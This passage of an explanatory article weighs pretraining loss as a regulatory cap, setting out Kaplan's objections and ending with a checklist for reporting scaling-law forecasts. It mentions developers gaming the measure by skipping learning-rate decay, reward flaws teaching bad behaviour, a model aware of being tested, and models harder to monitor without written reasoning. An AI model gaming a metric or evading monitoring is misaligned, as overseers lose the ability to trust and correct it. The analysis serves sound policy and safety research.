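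Kaplan replied on December 4 by publishing Anthropic's own losses, which fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 to 0.237 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 0.225 for an unreleased model. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool that is useful for forecasting a model's strength after pretraining, but sees three drawbacks to using it as a limit.

It ignores reinforcement learning. A limit between the losses of GPT-4.5 and o3 would have stopped the weaker model and allowed the stronger one.

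Developers could also make their models' loss look worse at almost no commercial cost, because customers don't choose models by their loss. One way is to change the learning-rate decay at the end of pretraining. The decay usually lowers loss by 1% to 3%, so leaving it out might add 0.008 to 0.023 to GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761. The gap between that model and OpenAI's stronger unreleased one, at 0.732, is only 0.029. A shared limit would have to specify the learning-rate schedule, the text and the tokenizer as carefully as a scaling-law study does.

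Kaplan's remaining objection is that a cap on pretraining would push laboratories to do more reinforcement learning on smaller models, where flaws in the reward can teach bad behaviour. Four Claude models that went through post-training together offer some support. In Anthropic's automated audits, misalignment scores fell from 3.19 for the weakest base model to 2.67 for the strongest. Kaplan considers this evidence preliminary, partly because the strongest model was also the most aware of being tested. Kaplan also concedes that models with lower loss can do more without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor.

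Pachocki and Kaplan disagree less than it seems, since Pachocki also wanted other measurements and Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning. Kaplan would add capability scores after training, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI is speeding up AI research.

The proposal has bigger weaknesses than forecast error. A 1% error at a loss of 0.74 is 0.007, or about two and a half weeks of progress at OpenAI's 2026 rate. The objections about reinforcement learning and manipulation would remain even if every laboratory could predict its loss exactly.

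### What to report

A reader who wants to check or reuse a forecast needs the following:

- Runs: the parameter count, steps, batch size, learning rate and seed of each one, including those left out of the fit and the reason.
- Counting rules: whether N includes embeddings, how C follows from N and D, and which validation text and tokenizer the losses refer to.
- Cutoff: the first step kept, and the forecasts from the other cutoffs tried.
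- Form: the full equation, and any alternatives that predicted about as well.
- Objective: the error measure, any Huber threshold, the starting values and the optimizer's tolerance.
- Held-out distances: the largest fitted value and the target value of N, S and C.
- Errors: the signed and absolute relative error for every held-out run, beside the seed noise and a simple baseline.
- Coefficients: all the digits, since rounding an exponent can shift the predictions, and the full list of bootstrap solutions.
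- Code: the fitting script and the table of losses it reads.
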